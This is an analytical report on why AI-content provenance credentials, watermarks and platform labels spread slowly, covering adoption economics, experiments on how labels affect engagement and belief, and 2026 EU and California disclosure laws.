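The camera industry seemed stuck in this way in 2025. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* reports that camera makers were waiting for news publishers to use credentials, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support them. PetaPixel had also spent two weeks testing a browser extension from the software company Digimarc that displays credentials, and found it mostly useless because hardly any photographs online had them.

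### How the losses multiply

An AI-made item gets a label from its mark only if four things happen in turn. The chance of a label is therefore a product of four shares:

**labelled = marked × still marked at upload × read × shown**

Each share counts only the items that made it through the previous step. Suppose generators mark 70% of AI-made items, and 60% of those still have their mark at upload. The platform reads half of the surviving marks and shows a label for 80% of the marks it reads. Although each of these invented shares is at least 50%, only about 17% of the AI-made items end up with a label (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.168).

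The platform controls only the last two shares. If it read every surviving mark and always showed a label, it would still label only 42% of items, because the other 58% arrive without a mark.

The formula also shows why one company's effort is worth more when others make an effort too. In the example, a platform that doubles its reading rate from 50% to 100% labels another 17% of AI-made items. If generators marked 95% of items and 90% of the marks survived until upload, the same work would label another 34%.

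Marking content with both a credential and a watermark reduces the losses before upload. If a credential survives 60% of the time and a watermark 90%, and the losses are independent, at least one survives 96% of the time. That would raise the labelled share from 17% to 27%, provided the platform can read both.

A label also has to reach viewers. OpenAI writes in a statement on the EU's transparency code that labels "only help where people encounter content". If half the viewers miss the notice, perhaps because it is in a video's description, the 17% in the example falls to about 8% of what they see.

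### What a missing credential means

Credentials on genuine photographs have a different network effect. In PetaPixel's view, the standard should aim to put a credential on every real photograph, so that people can distrust any picture without one. Whether that distrust is justified depends on how many real photographs carry a credential.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 images are fake and that only real images carry credentials. If 1% of the 800 real images have one, that is eight images, which leaves 992 without. Of those 992, 200 are fake, or 20.2%. A viewer would have put the chance of a fake at 20% before checking, so learning that an image has no credential barely helps them judge whether it is fake.

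If 90% of the real images carried credentials, the images without them would be 80 real ones and the same 200 fakes. The chance that an image without credentials is fake would then be 200 in 280, or about 71%. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause given the evidence.

| Real images with a credential | Images without one, out of 1,000 | Chance that an image without one is fake |
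|---|---|---|
| 1% | 992 | 20.2% |
| 50% | 600 | 33% |
| 90% | 280 | 71% |
| 99% | 208 | 96% |

Most of the benefit comes after coverage is already high. Raising coverage from almost zero to 50% adds 13 percentage points to the chance that an image without a credential is fake, and raising it from 50% to 90% adds another 38. Camera makers that adopt early therefore do much of the work before viewers can learn much from a missing credential.

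Platforms can also undo the camera makers' work by removing credentials. If cameras signed 90% of real photographs but platforms kept only 10% of the credentials, viewers would find credentials on 9% of real photographs, and the chance would fall back to about 22%.

Susser and colleagues note that treating missing provenance data as suspicious requires provenance tools to be applied to all content, real and synthetic, and the infrastructure to preserve and read that data to be widely available. Even at 90% coverage, 80 of the 280 images without credentials are real, and their owners would be suspected because they used an older camera.

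A news agency that receives a signed photograph can check the signature even if no other photograph is signed. Network effects therefore explain the slow spread among ordinary users better than among news organisations, which can agree with their own photographers to use the system.

### Which cameras and phones sign their pictures?

Camera makers have mostly started with those news organisations. According to Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*, Sony has offered its system to them since 2023, and Canon launched one for them in May 2026. Leica builds signing into several cameras. Nikon suspended its service in 2025 after a security flaw and had not restored it by 2 December 2026. Fujifilm and Panasonic back the standard but had not released a working system by then.

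On that date Sony opened its system to individual photographers with any of ten camera models. They need a signing licence, which Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* lists at $24.99 a year. The fee is small for a professional, but the photographers who pay it are the people whose participation would make missing credentials informative for everyone else. Sony also lets photographers publish a verification report and post its web address on social media, so viewers can check the report even if the platform strips the credential from the picture.

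Phones matter more for coverage because most people take their pictures with them. Google's Pixel 10 attaches credentials to every photo from its built-in camera app, and Google plans to bring them to video on the Pixel 8 and later models, 9to5Google reports. In 2025, Samsung's Galaxy S25 added credentials only to pictures edited with AI, so its unedited photos had none.

In September 2026 Apple introduced its own system, Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max in which the sensor signs the raw pixels. Apple (2026) criticises systems based on C2PA for attaching provenance data after capture, when compromised software may already have altered the picture, and for creating privacy risks by linking photographs to a device or person. Apple's servers check the sensor's signature, turn the raw data into a viewable picture and sign the result. Every picture gets the same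 Apple signature, so nobody can use it to tell which phone took the picture.

Sam Gregory, who works on video evidence of human rights abuses and helped write C2PA's study of possible harms, calls Apple's Reference Image design the most reliable yet for showing that a photo depicts reality (Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*). But photographers have to switch the mode on before taking a picture, so most iPhone photographs will still have no signature, and a missing signature will mean little. A second system also gives platforms a reason to wait, because they may have to support both or may choose the one that loses.

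*The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, by the Content Authenticity Initiative, reports that the Initiative has more than 6,000 members and that the Pixel 10 brought provenance to millions of people. IPTC's crawls in mid-2026 found hardly any images with credentials, so coverage has grown far more slowly than membership.

### An adoption game for five platforms

A small game shows how platforms can fail to adopt credentials even if all of them would benefit from adoption. Five platforms each decide whether to adopt. Adoption costs a platform 5, and the platform then gains 2 for every adopter, including itself.

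A platform that adopts alone gives up 5 and gains 2, for a net loss of 3. If one other platform has already adopted, the net loss is 1. The platform comes out ahead, by 1, only if two others have already adopted. If all five adopt, each is better off by 5.

No adoption and full adoption are therefore both stable, because in either case no platform wants to switch alone. The five platforms could go without adopting indefinitely, even though each would prefer that all of them adopt.

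Now suppose the gain also reaches platforms that don't adopt, so that every platform receives 2 for each adopter. The table compares the two versions.

| Other platforms that have adopted | Result of adopting | Result of staying out, if only adopters gain | Result of staying out, if everyone gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 8 |

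When every platform gains from each adoption, a platform does better by 3 in every row if it stays out. All five would still be better off if they all adopted, but each would do best if only the other four did. There is no tipping point, so waiting for one is useless. Getting the platforms to adopt would take a binding agreement, a payment or a law.

The first version is easier to escape. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner showed in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) that companies need not get stuck if they decide one after another and know each other's costs and benefits. In the five-platform game, the first platform can predict that adopting will make it worthwhile for the next ones to follow, so it adopts and the others follow. Companies get stuck when they are unsure what the others want, because each may be willing to follow but unwilling to risk going first.

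Real cases can lie between the two versions. If platforms that stay out receive half the gain, adoption by all five is still stable, but barely, because a platform is better off adopting only when all four others have adopted. If they receive more than five-eighths of the gain, a platform is never better off adopting.

### Which version fits the facts?

How much a platform gains by adopting first depends on whether it shows labels or preserves credentials. The platform's own viewers see its labels, so any benefit goes mostly to that platform. When a platform keeps a credential in the file, much of the benefit goes to whoever receives the file next, including rival platforms. Labelling is therefore closer to the first version of the game, and preserving credentials is closer to the second.

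The evidence fits this division fairly well. Labelling improved on most platforms between Indicator's two audits, while every platform in The Washington Post's test stripped the credentials. LinkedIn displays a credential's details but doesn't pass the credential on. But preserving credentials is also more expensive, so the same pattern could appear without any free-riding.

A platform may still gain by supporting credentials before its rivals do. Pennington (2025) reported in March that the BBC was particularly interested in publishing on LinkedIn because of its support for C2PA. If other publishers felt the same way, adopting first could help a platform attract them. The benefit would be larger for LinkedIn, which wants professional content, than for a platform that depends on funny videos.

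Generators have a clearer free-rider problem. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026), a review of watermarks for AI-written text, points out that the company that pays to add a watermark may not be the one that benefits. It may also lose users to a competitor that doesn't add watermarks, while much of the benefit goes to the public. A platform would like every generator to add watermarks, but it doesn't pay them to.

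Adoption has been partial for years, which neither version of the game predicts. *State-Robust Nash Predictions In Population Games* (2026) analyses a related game in which buyers and sellers each choose between two marketplaces, and each side gains only from the presence of the other. Outcomes are stable when everyone picks the same marketplace, but a mixed outcome is unstable because a few more sellers in one marketplace make it the better choice for buyers, which then attracts more sellers. The paper presents this as a deliberately simple example, not a full model of platform competition. But if generators and platforms behaved like its buyers and sellers, partial adoption should have moved to full adoption or none by now.

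Partial adoption makes more sense if platforms choose among several tasks with different benefits. A platform can read one generator's marks, ignore another's and strip all marks afterwards.

This also limits how much network effects can explain. Instagram can label a picture from OpenAI without TikTok's cooperation, as long as OpenAI has marked the picture. OpenAI began adding credentials to images from DALL·E 3 in 2024, according to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). In 2021 a platform could reasonably have said that there were no credentials to read. By March 2026 several of the most popular generators were marking their images, but Instagram still failed to label most of Indicator's test images.

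### What X's departure shows about coordination

X is the most prominent company to have left the coalition. It joined in 2021, as Twitter, when a platform had very little to gain from membership.

Elon Musk's purchase of the company is a simpler explanation for X's departure from C2PA than low adoption by other platforms. Pennington, who called X and Apple its "glaring omissions", suggested that X might regard credentials as a form of censorship. If so, more adopters would not have kept X in the coalition.

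X's departure made credentials less useful to everyone else, because many news pictures spread through X and lose their credentials there. But it didn't lead most other companies to leave, and the biggest AI companies joined the steering committee in 2024. The AI labels X was testing in November 2026 rely on its own detection software, so they don't depend on what other companies do.

### Separate detectors and a shared watermark

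Watermarks need even closer coordination than credentials, because a platform needs a detector from each watermark's owner. If ten generators each used their own watermark, five platforms would need 50 agreements to read them all. If they shared one watermark, the 15 companies would need only 15 agreements, one each with the watermark's owner.

Google's SynthID has moved some way towards that role. In 2025, the chipmaker Nvidia agreed to use it. On 19 May 2026, OpenAI began adding it to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, and extended it to audio on 31 July. The Korean internet company Kakao and the voice-generation company ElevenLabs also signed up in May. By July, Google listed Apple as a partner (Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*). Apple thus chose Google's watermark for AI content two months before it announced its own system for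 photographs.

OpenAI wanted a mark that would survive the loss of metadata. Google reports that in its own test of a SynthID version designed for partners, the detector found 99.72% of watermarks after the most damaging alterations tried, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 83.37% for the next best method.

The agreement is notable because OpenAI and Google compete directly. OpenAI accepted a rival's technology instead of promoting its own, and Google gained a partner whose images circulate widely. At its developer conference that month, Google (2026) acknowledged that the approach "only works at scale if more partners decide to watermark".

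Sharing a watermark didn't immediately produce a shared detector. When OpenAI launched its public checking tool, it covered only the company's own content, though OpenAI said it wanted to support checks across the industry. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the tool still doesn't detect content from other companies' models. Someone with a suspicious picture would therefore have had to try one company's tool after another.

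Google opened a broader tool, the SynthID Detector website, to the public on 7 October 2026 (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). It can detect marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, and Simons reported that support for Apple was coming soon (2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*).

Finding no watermark, like finding no credential, is more informative when coverage is wider. Suppose again that 20% of images are AI-made, and ignore false alarms. If the detector recognises half of the AI-made images, a clean result lowers the chance that an image is AI-made from 20% to 11%. If it recognises 90% of them, the chance falls to about 2%. Each new partner therefore makes the tool more useful for images from all the other companies, including genuine photographs.

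The website doesn't solve the platforms' problem, however. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, reports that the website has daily limits and that its terms ban bulk checking by software. Google counts about a million checks a day across its services, equal to about 1% of TikTok's daily uploads. A platform that wants to scan every upload would need a separate arrangement with Google, which competes with it for viewers through YouTube. OpenAI has offered an API for its checker since July, but the checker covers only OpenAI's own content.

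Google's ownership of SynthID may still help it spread. *Technology Adoption in the Presence of Network Externalities* (Katz and Shapiro, 1986) showed that a company that owns a technology may be willing to sell it below cost at first because it can profit later from a large network. Google could justify supporting early partners for the same reason. Nobody owns C2PA's open standard, so no company can expect to recover the cost of subsidising everyone else's adoption. The Content Authenticity Initiative accepts that open standards are slow to build but considers them the most important factor in adoption. An open standard also means that platforms don't have to depend on a competitor for access to a detector.

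### Could a few companies solve the problem by themselves?

OpenAI has written that effective content authentication "will require collective action", with platforms and others helping to retain metadata. The opposing view is that a handful of companies control enough generators and platforms to achieve most of this on their own. Google has popular generators, YouTube, the Pixel phone, the Chrome browser and the world's largest search engine. Meta has a generator and several of the largest platforms.

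The adoption game supports this view, because a company that owns more of the platforms keeps more of the benefit from each adoption. If one company owned three of the five platforms, adopting on all three would cost it 15 and bring each of them 6, or 18 in total, so it would come out ahead even if no other platform adopted. It would also adopt in the version where everyone shares the gain, because each adoption would cost it 5 and bring its three platforms 6 in total.

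Agreements between just two companies can also achieve a lot. In May 2026, Meta planned to start labelling camera-captured media with credentials on Instagram, including photos and videos from Pixel phones, according to Search Engine Journal. That required one phone maker and one platform. Google was also adding checks for credentials and SynthID to Search and Chrome, so that some viewers could check a picture without help from the website showing it. Browser makers had earlier used a similar position to promote HTTPS, which encrypts web connections.

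Suppose a few large companies made 80% of the AI content on a platform and marked all of it. If 90% of the marks survived until upload, and the platform read 95% of those and showed labels for 95% of the marks it read, it would label about 65% of its AI content. That is almost four times the share in the first example, even if small generators marked nothing. Nobody publishes the real shares, but Susser and colleagues also treat the concentration of AI providers as an advantage for measuring how much AI content is in circulation.

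The remaining third would include a disproportionate share of deliberately deceptive content, which large companies can't fix by cooperating with each other. But they could label most of the AI content that people post without trying to hide its origin.

However, controlling both the generator and the platform has not been enough to ensure labeling so far. In Indicator's October 2025 audit, Google and Meta regularly failed to label files from their own generators.

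## Do platforms lose users, creators or revenue by labelling AI content?

Cost, legal risk and network effects only partly explain why platforms fail to adopt the available provenance and detection tools. Critics suspect that platforms also hold back because labelling AI content is bad for business.

Platforms sell advertising, so they earn more the longer people watch. AI content can hold people's attention, and the platform pays nothing to make it. Several platforms also promote their own generators, and a label that lowers viewers' opinion of AI content makes those products less attractive to creators. When a fake video deceives people, most of the harm falls on them, on the person depicted or on the public, rather than on the platform. Alon Yamin, chief executive of Copyleaks, which would profit if platforms bought more detection software, argued that platforms had no financial incentive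 to restrict AI videos while users kept clicking on them, according to The Star's *AI videos have flooded social media. No one was ready*, a reprint of a 2025 New York Times article.

But Yamin also said that if AI made 90% of what people saw, users might start to doubt the quality of the whole platform, which would give it a financial reason to act. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* cites a 2025 Pew survey in which 76% of US adults said it was very or extremely important to be able to tell AI content from human work, but only 12% felt confident that they could. Advertisers also have reason to avoid appearing next to frauds and fakes.

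Both arguments could be right, because unlabelled AI content could benefit a platform this quarter and still drive people away over several years. Experiments on labels can test the short-term benefit much better than the long-term loss.

### What labels cost on real platforms

The largest field dataset comes from TikTok. In *Made with AI*, Carney, Riveros and Tully (2024) studied responses to posts before and after the platform began to require disclosure of AI content. They analysed 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, according to *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, a summary for marketers by Science Says. Posts that disclosed AI use received 7 to 8% fewer likes and about 7% less engagement overall.

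Creators chose which posts to disclose, so those posts may have differed from the rest in other ways. But Carney and colleagues also ran eight preregistered experiments, and disclosure reduced engagement in those too. Participants thought creators who used AI had put in about 16% less effort, and felt about 15% less connected to them. The researchers ruled out concerns about quality and a general dislike of AI as explanations. The penalty disappeared when the disclosure named a tool that sounded hard to use, Photoshop's Neural Filters.

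A randomised field experiment with more than 1.8 million consumers also found a loss. *The Impact of Realism and AI Disclosure on Virtual Influencer Effectiveness* tested AI-generated characters that promote products. Disclosing that a character was artificial reduced link clicks and the number of people who watched for at least three seconds, particularly if the character looked very realistic. The effect reversed among people who had dealt with such characters before, so the loss may shrink as AI content becomes familiar.

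The losses can be much larger when people are spending money. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter began requiring AI disclosure in August 2023. Wang and Liang (2026), in *How to Disclose?*, compared projects that used AI with all other projects, before and after the change. They estimate that the rule cut the money raised by AI projects by 39.8% and the number of backers by 23.9%. The losses were larger when AI did more of the work or the disclosure had a cheerful tone, and smaller when the creator explained AI's role in detail.

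Kickstarter takes a percentage of what projects raise, so a drop in funding for AI projects could have substantially reduced its revenue. But some backers may have moved their money to projects without AI. Kickstarter would have lost no revenue on that money, and the shift would have exaggerated the estimated loss, because the comparison group would have gained what the AI projects lost.

Labelling affects a platform's income most directly through advertising. MediaCat's *AI disclosure* reports on an analysis of eight studies, some using data from Meta, in which disclosing AI use lowered click-through rates by 2.23 percentage points. Many online advertisements get clicks from only one or two viewers in a hundred, so their rates can't fall by that much. Still, advertisers who expect disclosure to reduce clicks have a reason to avoid it, and platforms that charge by the click have a reason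 not to require it. This could help explain why Resemble AI found almost no disclosure of AI use in advertisements.

For ordinary posts, the creator's loss from a label is a poor guide to the platform's, because someone who loses interest in a labelled video usually swipes to the next one, where the platform can show another advertisement. Suppose that AI posts attract 10% of all engagement and that labels reduce engagement with them by 7%. If none of the lost attention moved to other posts, total engagement would fall by 0.7%, and a company with $150 billion a year in advertising revenue might lose about $1 billion. If nine-tenths of it moved, the loss would be about $100 million. Carney and colleagues measured likes, comments and shares, not time spent in the app, so we can't tell from their data which figure is closer.

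### Why many experiments find no loss

Several survey experiments found no effect on engagement. Sherlock Communications describes one with 911 participants in which labels helped people recognise AI content without significantly changing how likely they were to like, comment or share. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people saw AI images with labels of varying detail. They considered the more detailed labels more transparent but engaged no less. Wang and Liang, however, report that disclosure could make viewers of short videos more willing to engage, especially if they thought the AI was capable. Their study surveyed nearly 500 people, according to The Decision Lab's *This Video Was Made by AI*.

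These results conflict less with the TikTok data than they seem to. If 20% of viewers would normally like a post, a 7% reduction brings that down to 18.6%. An experiment with one answer per person would need about 13,000 people in each group to detect that change reliably. Asking each person about several posts reduces that number, but a survey of a few hundred people could still easily miss an effect that matters to a creator with a million followers. Participants were also mostly predicting their own behaviour, which is weaker evidence than what people did on TikTok.

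Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) measured actual newsletter sign-ups in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*. They showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a closely matched AI image, each with or without a label naming its source, and offered them the newsletter. Sign-up rates ranged from 36.5% to 39.3% across the groups, so neither the AI image nor its label made a clear difference.

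People's beliefs about the image mattered more. Those who thought it was AI-made were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the newsletter, even when it was a real photograph. Without a label, people could hardly tell the real photograph from the AI image, as 47% thought the first was AI-made and 46% thought the second was.

Adena and colleagues conclude that AI images increase demand when they go unnoticed and reduce it when people recognise them. If so, this would strongly support the charge against platforms, because a label would reduce demand most for the most deceptive images. But the researchers randomly assigned only the images, not whether people believed they were AI-generated. Someone who already distrusted the publisher may have been more likely both to suspect AI and to turn down the newsletter.

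Labels may also do platforms little harm because people ignore them. In 29 days of October 2024, Instagram displayed its "AI info" label more than a trillion times, and users clicked on it or took some other action about 60 million times, according to Meta. That is roughly one action for every 17,000 displays. Meta counts a view whenever the label appears on screen, even if nobody notices it. A small label like this probably has little effect on engagement, but it probably informs few people.

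### What labels do to belief

*Implied Authenticity Effect?*, by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, measured what viewers gain from labels on AI images, which a platform could weigh against any loss of engagement. The experiment involved 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. Each saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with real news photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. One group saw no labels. In the other two groups, three of the six AI images had a label, which read "AI-generated" in one group and "Misleading" in the other.

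Participants judged whether each event had really happened, on a scale rescaled to run from 0 (definitely not authentic) to 1 (definitely authentic). A label lowered the score of an AI image by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations, and the two wordings worked equally well. An earlier American study found a smaller effect of 0.14 standard deviations for "AI-generated".

Seeing the labels also led people to give unlabelled images slightly higher scores, by 0.019 on average (0.057 standard deviations). This is called the "implied authenticity effect". When a platform labels some AI images, viewers may assume that images without a label are not AI-generated.

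The side effect isn't necessarily bad, because many of the unlabelled images were real. Scores rose by 0.024 for real photographs and by 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and the second increase could easily have been chance. The study was too small to establish whether the two increases really differ. If they do, the side effect was mostly to increase trust in real photographs.

The average figures also allow a rough estimate of what share of AI images a platform must label to do more good than harm. If labelling lowers belief in labelled AI images by 0.091 and raises belief in unlabelled ones by 0.019, average belief in AI images falls only when the platform labels more than about 17% of them (0.019 ÷ (0.091 + 0.019)). Science Feedback found visible marks on 16.5% of AI-made misinformation in Europe, very close to that threshold.

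*Drowning in AI Slop*, a later audit, found better coverage. It examined 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube that experts had checked by hand, and found platform labels on 33% of the deepfakes. At that rate, average belief would fall by about 0.017, less than a fifth of the effect of labelling every deepfake. This estimate assumes the side effect stays the same at every level of coverage. That may be wrong, since people who see very few labels have little reason to rely on them.

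Other studies differ on how strong the side effect is. *It Works When It Works*, which used political images, found only limited evidence of it. In an experiment reviewed in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with AI images, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made ones. They also made people doubt true claims that came with a labelled AI image.

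Labels are also a weak defence against persuasion. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested messages on 1,601 Americans and found that labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*). A label can change what people think about a message's origin without changing whether its argument convinces them. Overall, AI labels help viewers modestly, and the benefit depends heavily on how much of the AI content is labelled. A platform that labels only a small part of it may annoy its creators and give viewers almost no benefit.

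### OpenAI's unreleased text watermark

The best-documented case of a commercial reason for holding back one of these tools involves OpenAI, which makes a generator rather than running a platform. OpenAI developed a watermark for ChatGPT's text that slightly changes how the model chooses words so that a detector can later recognise the pattern. In August 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that the tool had been ready for about a year while the company argued over whether to release it. Nearly 30% of the ChatGPT users OpenAI had surveyed said they would use ChatGPT less if it added a watermark and a competitor didn't.

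OpenAI publicly gave other reasons. It said the watermark survived light paraphrasing, but that people could defeat it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It also worried that detection would stigmatise people who use AI to help them write in a second language. These are real problems, so the survey doesn't prove that OpenAI made its decision for financial reasons. Fábrega and colleagues likewise list lower use as only one of the reported reasons, though they think disclosing that content is AI-made generally goes against AI companies' business interests.

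People's survey answers also overstate what they will do, and the question was about the worst case for OpenAI, in which it alone added a watermark. Users have less reason to leave if every competitor adds one too, so each company has a reason to wait for the others. Google began watermarking text from its Gemini app in 2024, which made that worst case less likely.

OpenAI has since added Google's SynthID watermark to its images and audio. Text may be different because some of its users have more to lose from a watermark. A student who hands in an essay written by ChatGPT has a strong reason to switch to a product without one, while someone who makes a birthday card with it has almost no reason to. Marking content is commercially risky when it exposes the paying customers, who for a platform are advertisers.

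### The turn against low-quality AI content

During 2026, platforms began to treat some AI content as a problem for their business. *Can the apps stop AI slop?* (Hutchinson, 2026) listed the measures in place by August. Snapchat had announced that it would stop recommending videos made entirely with AI in Spotlight, its feed of short videos. Pinterest let users reduce the amount of AI content they saw. YouTube and X had limited what creators could earn from some kinds of AI content, and LinkedIn had added a way to report AI-written comments. Hutchinson concluded that the platforms had overestimated their users' enthusiasm for AI, although they were still encouraging people to use it.

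On 31 December 2025, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that "authenticity is fast becoming a scarce resource" and that individual creators would become more valuable as synthetic content spread, according to Net Influencer. Instagram had also changed its ranking that month to favour original content over posts that seemed templated or automated. In May 2026, EMARKETER's *Instagram’s optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* warned that people might leave Meta's platforms if they felt unsure what to trust.

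YouTube changed its labels in the same month. According to its post *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*, the company adds a label itself if its systems detect significant photorealistic AI use that the creator hasn't disclosed. It also moved the notice for realistic AI content from the video's description, where it had been in The Washington Post's test, to directly below long videos and on top of the picture in Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. Creators can correct a label they think is wrong, but not if they made the video with YouTube's own AI tools or if the video's credentials record it as fully AI-generated.

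YouTube keeps the label in place when the signal is strong and lets the creator overrule a classifier, which fits the evidence on reliability well. The weakness is that a dishonest creator can also overrule the classifier.

YouTube also promised that a label alone would not affect a video's recommendations or its eligibility to earn money. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites such policies as evidence that platforms reward AI and human work alike. But a label could still reduce a video's reach indirectly, because recommendation systems respond to viewers' behaviour. If the label leads fewer people to like or finish the video, the system may show it to fewer people, even if the label is not one of its inputs.

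### Meta's rules of December 2026

Meta made a similar promise in May 2026, when Instagram introduced an optional "AI creator" label for accounts and said it wouldn't affect how their posts were recommended. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reported that by September, accounts featuring an AI-generated person had to carry a label saying so or lose their place in recommendations, and with it much of their chance to earn money.

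On 2 December, Meta extended this approach to individual posts on Instagram and Facebook. Creators must now label realistic AI-generated images, as they already had to for realistic video and audio. If Meta's systems detect an unlabelled post that needs a label, Meta limits the post's reach and notifies the creator, who can either disclose the AI use or ask for a review. Accounts that repeatedly break the rule lose recommendations more broadly. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* that obviously unreal content and minor edits are exempt, so photographers who remove a speck of dust should not need a label.

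Legal deadlines fell at about the same time, so we can't tell from the timing alone whether Meta acted out of self-interest. The rules themselves are better evidence, because a legal duty to label content doesn't require a platform to show unlabelled posts to fewer people. Snapchat went further and refused to recommend some AI videos at all. Platforms seem to have found that AI detection helps them directly, by keeping low-effort, repetitive content from crowding out posts that people value more.

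The rules also protect Meta's interest in AI. Meta still builds generators into its apps, and creators can use them freely as long as they disclose it. Meta penalizes creators for hiding AI use, so it can discourage deception without telling users to make less AI content.

Penalties for not disclosing AI use give creators more reason to disclose it. *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?* (2026), an economic analysis of disclosure rules, notes that creators decide whether to reveal AI use based on how they expect viewers to react and how strictly the platform enforces its rules. Before these penalties, creators who disclosed AI use risked losing about 7% of engagement, if the TikTok result applies elsewhere, while those who didn't disclose it risked very little.

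Suppose recommendations bring in 70% of a post's views. A 10% chance of losing them is an expected loss of 7% of views, the same as the loss from labelling, so creators do better by concealing AI use only if the chance is below 10%. Meta wouldn't need very good detection to make disclosure the better choice. However, creators can get their recommendations back by adding the label after Meta catches them. If this typically saves half of the recommended views, the chance of detection has to reach 20% before disclosure is the better choice. In March 2026, Instagram labelled only 14% of Indicator's test files, which came straight from well-known generators. The threat of penalties for repeat offenders makes concealment riskier, but it matters less to people who can open a new account.

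Creators now bear much of the work and risk. They have to know the rules, decide what counts as realistic and ask for a review when the software is wrong. Hutchinson expects the stricter enforcement to produce more false positives, and Instagram has acknowledged that its systems "may not always get this right". Disclosure by creators also helps Meta legally, because the user is then the one claiming that AI made the picture.

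Requiring creators to disclose AI use makes sense when a file arrives unmarked, since the creator knows how they made it and Meta can only estimate. The requirement is harder to justify when the file already carries a credential or a readable watermark. *Drowning in AI Slop* found that by September 2026 all four platforms it studied applied labels automatically, and that platforms added a larger share of the labels than in earlier audits. But they labelled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard provenance signals. For the other 39%, the platform had evidence that AI made the file but left it to the uploader to tell viewers.

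## Did platforms and AI companies act once the law required it?

Several of the changes in 2026 happened close to legal deadlines. Meta, for instance, announced its limits on unlabelled AI posts on 2 December, the day a European grace period for generators ended. But the new laws mostly apply to generators, and in Europe and the United States, platforms made many of their changes before any law specifically required them.

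### Europe: generators must mark, platforms must reduce risk

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It requires companies that supply generative AI systems to mark the images, video, sound and text those systems produce so that software can detect them as AI-made. Organisations that use the systems must disclose when they publish a deepfake, or an AI-written text on a matter of public interest that no editor has taken responsibility for. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin, a late amendment gave suppliers of systems already on the market until 2 December to add the marks. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

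Platforms mostly escape these duties. According to another law firm, Reed Smith, the European Commission's final guidelines confirm that a platform that only distributes other people's AI-generated content doesn't count as a user of the AI system, even if it shows a label. The Act also exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A hobbyist's deepfake can therefore spread unlabeled on Instagram without anyone breaking Article 50, as long as the generator marked the file.

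Platforms' main European duty comes from Article 35 of the Digital Services Act. It requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to take reasonable and effective measures against the serious risks their services create, and has applied to the first of them since 2023. The article lists prominent markings on deepfakes as one possible measure, but a platform may argue that other measures suit its risks better. The duty is much vaguer than the AI Act's marking requirement, but the maximum fine, 6% of worldwide turnover, is twice as high.

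A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, turns Article 50 into specific tasks. Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act* (2026) reports that the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, found no single marking technique good enough, so the code generally calls for generators to use both signed metadata and a watermark. Companies that sign the code must also offer detection tools, mostly free of charge, and make their watermark detection work together by 2 February 2027. According to Slaughter and May, detecting AI content that has lost its marks remains optional because the code treats the methods as too immature.

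By 18 November, 103 organisations had signed the code's section for generators, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, according to the European Commission. The list did not include TikTok, X, Midjourney or Adobe, even though Adobe helped found C2PA. Companies that don't sign must still obey the law, but they have to show regulators in other ways that they comply.

### California: did SB 1000 change the platform duties?

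California's AI Transparency Act is much more specific about what platforms must do. It took effect for AI generators on 2 August 2026, and will apply to large platforms from 1 January 2027 and to makers of cameras and phones from 2028. Large platforms include social media, search engines, file-sharing services and mass messaging services with more than two million monthly users.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000, an amendment that mainly rewrote the rules for generators, on 30 September. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that the amendment extended the law to generators with fewer than a million monthly users and ended the duty to offer users a visible notice. Generators must still embed a hidden notice in images, video and sound.

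SB 1000 changed the definition of "provenance data" to data in a format that follows a widely adopted standard. The text published by CalMatters (2026) shows that the bill did not amend the section on platform duties, which uses that term and already limited platforms' main duties to such data.

A second law signed the same day, AB 2713, did rewrite the platform duties. Comparing its final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) with the earlier wording in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.3.1* shows these changes:

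| Duty from 1 January 2027 | Before AB 2713 | After AB 2713 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect provenance data | If embedded in or attached to the content | Also if "otherwise associated with" the content |
| Let users inspect it | On the platform, through a link, or by downloading the content with its data | On the platform, through a link, or by downloading the data in a form that is hard to attach to other content |
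| Don't knowingly strip it, where technically feasible | From content uploaded to or distributed on the platform | Also from content downloaded from the platform |
| Personal information | No specific rule | No duty to keep or show it |

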